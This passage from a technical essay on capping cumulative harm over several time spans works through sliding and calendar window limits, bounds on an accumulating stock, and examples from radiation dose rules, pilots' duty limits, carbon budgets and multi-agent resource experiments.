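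| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| one coordinator | 64% | 32% |
| separate agents that can exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| separate agents that cannot | 7% | 2% |

Larger teams often failed to act at all. As teams that could exchange messages grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10%. Adding a lead agent improved the result at every team size. Teams of 4 and 8 outperformed the coordinator when their lead was told to rank jobs by value, so separate agents don't necessarily do worse.

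This is good evidence that agents can waste a shared budget even when each has a reasonable task. It doesn't test the sum of individual budgets, because the agents had no separate limits. It doesn't test accumulated harm either, because the score measures completed work and nothing the agents use up in one episode reduces what is available in the next.

A simulated fishery comes closer, because its stock carries over from round to round. In Rehm (2026), *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, five agents fish in a lake for up to 12 rounds. After each harvest, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. The agents need 35 fish a round in total, which a full lake of 100 can supply forever. But if the stock falls to 60, the same harvest leaves 50 for the next round, then 30, then none. Overuse is harder to correct here than in groundwater that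 cleans itself, because the fish stock regrows more slowly the smaller it is, while the groundwater loses more solvent per day the dirtier it is.

Without binding rules, 52.5% of 40 groups lasted all 12 rounds with no agent starving, although there were enough fish for everyone. The share rose to 75% when agents could vote on rules, such as catch limits, that a program then enforced. This difference is not statistically significant after correction for Rehm's six comparisons. In two harsher versions, where the lake's capacity shrank over time, at most 5% of groups succeeded with or without such rules. In the harshest version, starting with a shared reserve of 100 units raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%.

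## Combining limits over several time spans

Regulators can rarely measure a harm exactly, so they often limit it over several time spans at once. A typical set has a cap κ on each step, a cap B on the total in any window of W consecutive steps, and a lifetime cap D. The factory's controller then has to satisfy

c_t ≤ min{κ, B − (c_{t−1} + … + c_{t−W+1}), z_t}

where z_t is the remaining lifetime budget. Suppose the caps are 1 unit a day, 10 units in any 30 days and 100 units in total. The factory can release a unit a day for ten days, but then has to wait until day 30, when the first release drops out of the window.

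### What a window adds

To bound the stock, divide the past into blocks of W days, counting back from today. Each block contains at most B units. A release in the latest block has a weight of at most 1 in today's stock, one in the block before it at most (1−δ)^W, and so on. From a clean start, therefore,

H_t ≤ B[1 + (1−δ)^W + (1−δ)^{2W} + …] = B/(1 − (1−δ)^W)

For a limit of 10 units in any 30 days and δ = 0.005, the bound on the stock is 72 units, well below the damage threshold of 100. The stock can approach 72 only if the factory releases all 10 units on one day of every 30. If the factory keeps to the 30-day limit and releases at most 1 unit a day, the stock can approach only 70.

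With W = 1 the formula gives the κ/δ bound for a per-step limit, and as W grows it approaches the bound for a total budget. The highest budgets that keep the stock at or below 100 at δ = 0.005 are:

| Window | Highest budget B | Average release per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 30 days | 13.96 | 0.47 |
| 100 days | 39.4 | 0.39 |
| 365 days | 83.9 | 0.23 |
| 3,650 days | 100 | 0.03 |

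A longer window allows larger bursts but a lower average, because the designer has to assume that the factory will use the whole budget at the worst time. Adding a daily cap allows a higher average. If the factory can't release more than 1 unit a day, it needs months to use a yearly budget, and some of the solvent fades in the meantime, so the highest safe budget for 365 days rises from 83.9 to 108 units.

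Like a per-step limit, a window limit depends on an estimate of the fade rate. If the true rate is 0.002 instead of 0.005, a factory that spreads its 10 units evenly over every 30 days passes 100 units after about 458 days. If harm is permanent, the window no longer bounds the stock, because the factory can add 10 units in every window. The stock can then reach 100 after 280 days, and the release on day 300 pushes it past 100. Permanent harm still needs a lifetime cap or a level constraint.

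Even then, a window can be useful alongside the other limits. In the earlier example, permanent solvent took 30 days to reach the groundwater, so the safe stopping point depended on how much was on its way. A cap of 10 units in any 30 days means at most 10 units can be in transit. A controller with only the groundwater reading can therefore keep releasing solvent as long as the reading is below 90.

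### Sliding and calendar windows

The bound assumes a sliding window, which covers every run of W consecutive days. Many rules instead use calendar windows, which reset on fixed dates. A factory with a calendar budget of 10 units per 30-day month can release 10 units in the last ten days of one month and 10 more in the first ten days of the next, so some 30-day periods contain 20 units.

For the stock, the boundary adds at most one extra budget:

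H_t ≤ B + B/(1 − (1−δ)^W)

With 10 units a month, this is 82 instead of 72, which is still safe. With 14 units a month and at most 1 unit a day, the choice of window matters because the stock stays below 98 with a sliding window but can reach 104 with a calendar one.

### Radiation at work

Regulators measure a worker's radiation dose in millisieverts (mSv), a unit that weights radiation by its effect on the body. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the international recommendation, an average of 20 mSv a year over defined five-year periods, with no single year above 50 mSv. A worker can therefore receive more than 20 mSv in one year if the doses in the other years are low enough to keep the five-year average within the limit.

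Radiation dose rules define their five-year windows differently. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) sets a limit of 20 mSv a year and lets authorities permit up to 50 in special circumstances, provided the average over any five consecutive years stays within 20. The Government of Canada's *Radiation Protection Regulations* (2000) allow 50 mSv in a calendar year and 100 in each fixed five-year period. Under the Canadian caps, a worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years, which is twice what the European rule allows in five.

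A similar gap exists in the US, where employers can choose when their radiation year begins. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considered a worker who moved to a second employer whose year was just starting, and decided that the worker could receive the full annual limit of 5 rem (50 mSv) again, not just the remaining 1 rem.

How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. According to CNSC's *Protecting workers*, a page by Canada's nuclear regulator, the limits protect against effects such as cancer and rest on the linear no-threshold model, in which cancer risk rises in proportion to dose. If that model is correct, every dose adds lasting risk, however small. Receiving 200 mSv in four years and nothing in the next six then carries about the same risk as receiving 20 mSv a year for ten years. The lack of a lifetime cap is a more serious gap. A Canadian worker who averages 20 mSv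 a year for 40 years can accumulate 800 mSv without exceeding either cap.

Germany closes this gap by adding a lifetime limit of 400 mSv to the yearly and five-year caps, according to *Limit values in radiation protection* from BfS, the country's radiation protection office. A worker who receives 20 mSv every year reaches the lifetime limit after 20 years. The limit doesn't cover natural background radiation or medical treatment, which together add about 4 to 5 mSv a year for the average person in Germany, or at least 200 mSv over 50 years.

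The Canadian rules also deal with delayed harm. A radioactive substance that a worker inhales may irradiate the body for decades, so for adults the regulations count the dose from the next 50 years at the time of intake. This is the same remedy as recording the cost of a leaking drum on the day it is buried.

But if a harm has no safe threshold, staying under a cap still leaves some risk. BfS describes its limits as the point above which the risk is unacceptable, and employers must also keep doses as far below them as possible. The equivalent in a CMDP would be to penalize cost in the reward as well as constrain it.

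The US may soon drop that second part. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the NRC wants to remove the requirement to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", although it still considers the linear model the best available. Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh comparing the requirement to telling drivers to stay under the speed limit and also drive as slowly as is reasonable. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists objects that companies would lose an incentive to maintain protective practices. The speeding comparison fits poorly if the linear model is right, because radiation dose, unlike excess speed, adds up over a career.

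### Pilots' hours

Fatigue also builds up, but sleep removes it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) distinguishes between transient fatigue, which develops within a day or two, cumulative fatigue, which builds up over several days of slightly too little sleep, and the tiredness that comes with working at night. The FAA's *Flightcrew Member Duty and Rest Requirements* (2012) limits both flight time and the flight duty period, which runs from reporting for work until the aircraft parks after the last flight. For a crew without relief pilots, the limits in that rule and in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative limitations* (2012) are:

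| Time span | Flight time | Flight duty period |
|---|---|---|
| one duty period | 8 or 9 hours | depends on start time and number of flights |
| any 168 hours (7 days) | no separate limit | 60 hours |
| any 672 hours (28 days) | 100 hours | 190 hours |
| any 365 days | 1,000 hours | no separate limit |

Boeing objected to the 28-day duty limit because there was no scientific evidence that an event 672 hours ago has a predictable effect on alertness now. The stock equation supports the objection if fatigue fades quickly. If half of it disappeared each day, for example, an hour flown 28 days ago would have a weight of less than one hundred-millionth, and a limit of 9 hours a day would by itself keep the accumulated level below 18 hours.

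The FAA defended the longer windows mainly as a way to limit the average while allowing busy periods. A pilot can be on flight duty for 60 hours in one week, but the 28-day limit holds the weekly average to 47.5. The yearly limit on flight time averages about 83 hours a month, which the agency considered safe after decades of experience. A pilots' union asked why flying 100 hours a month should be acceptable for ten months but not for twelve. The FAA replied that it knew of no data showing that higher totals were safe. The lack of data is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that fatigue lasts for a year.

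The night rules show more clearly why limits should cover more than a single duty period. The 2012 rule sets shorter duty limits at night, but these are the same on the first night as on the fifth. The FAA's modeling showed that pilots' performance got much worse after the third consecutive night, because daytime sleep is less restorative. The rule therefore allows three consecutive nights, or five if the pilot gets a two-hour rest break during each. In the model, five nights with these breaks were safer than three without them.

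US rules have also moved from calendar windows to sliding ones. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight time limitations and rest requirements*, an older set of limits for domestic flights, allows 100 hours in a calendar month and 30 in any 7 consecutive days. The monthly cap alone would allow nearly 200 hours in 28 days across a month boundary, but the weekly cap reduces this to 120. A short sliding window can thus prevent much of the excess that a longer calendar window allows. The newer rule counts consecutive hours partly because months differ in length and airlines start their calendar days at different times.

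The UK CAA's *ORO.FTL.210 Flight times and duty periods* combines a fixed limit of 900 flight hours in a calendar year with a rolling limit of 1,000 in any 12 consecutive months. The rolling limit restricts how much a pilot can fly when a busy end to one year is followed by a busy start to the next.

None of these limits measures fatigue itself. The US totals leave out private flying, and the rule is optional for cargo airlines. Hour limits also don't address the radiation that crews receive at high altitude, which BfS counts as occupational exposure. BfS estimates that a flight from Munich to Japan gives a dose of up to 0.1 mSv. If such a flight takes 12 hours, flying 1,000 hours a year could add about 8 mSv annually, or more than 300 mSv over 40 years. A pilot who recovers fully from fatigue after every flight would still accumulate this dose.

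### A total in place of yearly targets

As the Canadian Climate Institute argues in *Taking stock*, climate change is a stock problem, because total emissions over a long period matter more than emissions in any one year. Climate policy often treats it as a flow problem by starting from a target for a single year, such as 2030.

Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes in 2020 and has to halve this by 2030. If it cuts 5 million tonnes every year, it emits 725 million tonnes from 2021 to 2030. If it makes the whole cut in 2030, it emits 950 million. Both paths meet the target. A cap for every year would limit the total but also fix the timing. A carbon budget limits only the total, so the country can use the rising carbon price described earlier to weigh when to make the cuts.

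The institute proposes budgets for consecutive five-year periods. Because these are calendar windows, a country can emit a lot at the end of one period and the start of the next, but this makes little difference when the harm is nearly permanent. The budgets limit such harm only if their sum over all periods is limited. Budgets that start at 400 million tonnes and halve every five years never total more than 800 million, while the total for budgets that stay at 100 million grows without limit.

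### Keeping the window in the state

Under a total budget, the agent needs to track only its cumulative cost, which McMahan and Zhu call a sufficient statistic. Under a sliding window, it also needs to know when each cost occurred. Suppose two factories have each released 9 units in the last 29 days, one at the start of that period and the other at the end. Both may release 1 unit today, but the first will soon regain its allowance, while the second has to wait almost three weeks. The state therefore has to include each of the last W−1 costs.

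This can make planning require much more computation. If the factory releases either 0 or 1 unit a day and may release 10 in any 30 days, about 37 million different 29-day histories satisfy the limit, compared with the 101 possible totals under a lifetime budget of 100. Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, note that with |X| possible actions and a window of w steps, the number of histories can grow as |X|^(w−1). *Expected Window Mean-Payoff* (2018) studies a related problem involving average rewards over a limited window. Its algorithm takes time exponential in the window length if the window condition applies from the start, but only polynomial time if an initial period doesn't count, an exemption that a limit on harm usually can't allow.

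Enforcing a limit over a time window takes much less computation than planning how best to use it. A program only has to store the recent costs and block any release that would exceed the limit. If the agent can always choose an action with no cost, it will always have a permitted action.

Hosseini and colleagues tested such a check on video recommendations, where a sliding window limited how often each category could appear. Over 5,000 rounds, a method that chose the most promising permitted category never violated the limit and earned an average reward of 0.488. A method that penalized violations using Lagrange multipliers earned the same reward but violated the limit 4,163 times, nearly as often as a method with no constraint. The unconstrained method earned 0.498, so exact enforcement reduced the reward by about 2% in this test.

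Sometimes the agent does not need the history. Hosseini and colleagues prove that for a class of window limits that includes caps on a sum, repeating one action is optimal if the reward is concave and the run is a whole number of windows long. The factory can therefore release a third of a unit every day and earn 20 units of profit in 60 days, as much as any permitted schedule. Over 45 days, which is not a whole number of windows, the constant release earns 15, while two ten-day bursts, starting on days 0 and 30, earn 20. The result also assumes that the factory can sell the same amount every day. If orders come irregularly, a constant release wastes allowance in the same way as a per-step limit.

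A designer can also replace the history with a single number that fades, at the cost of some allowance:

S_{t+1} = (1−η)S_t + c_t ≤ L

Here η is a fade rate that the designer chooses. The most the factory can release in W days is L at the beginning and then ηL on each later day, so setting

L = B/(1 + (W−1)η)

guarantees the window limit. For 10 units in any 30 days and η = 1/30, L is 5.1. The factory can release about 5 units in a burst but only 0.17 a day in the long run, half of what the exact window allows. At η = 0.2, it can release 0.29 a day in the long run, but L falls to 1.5, so there is little room for bursts.
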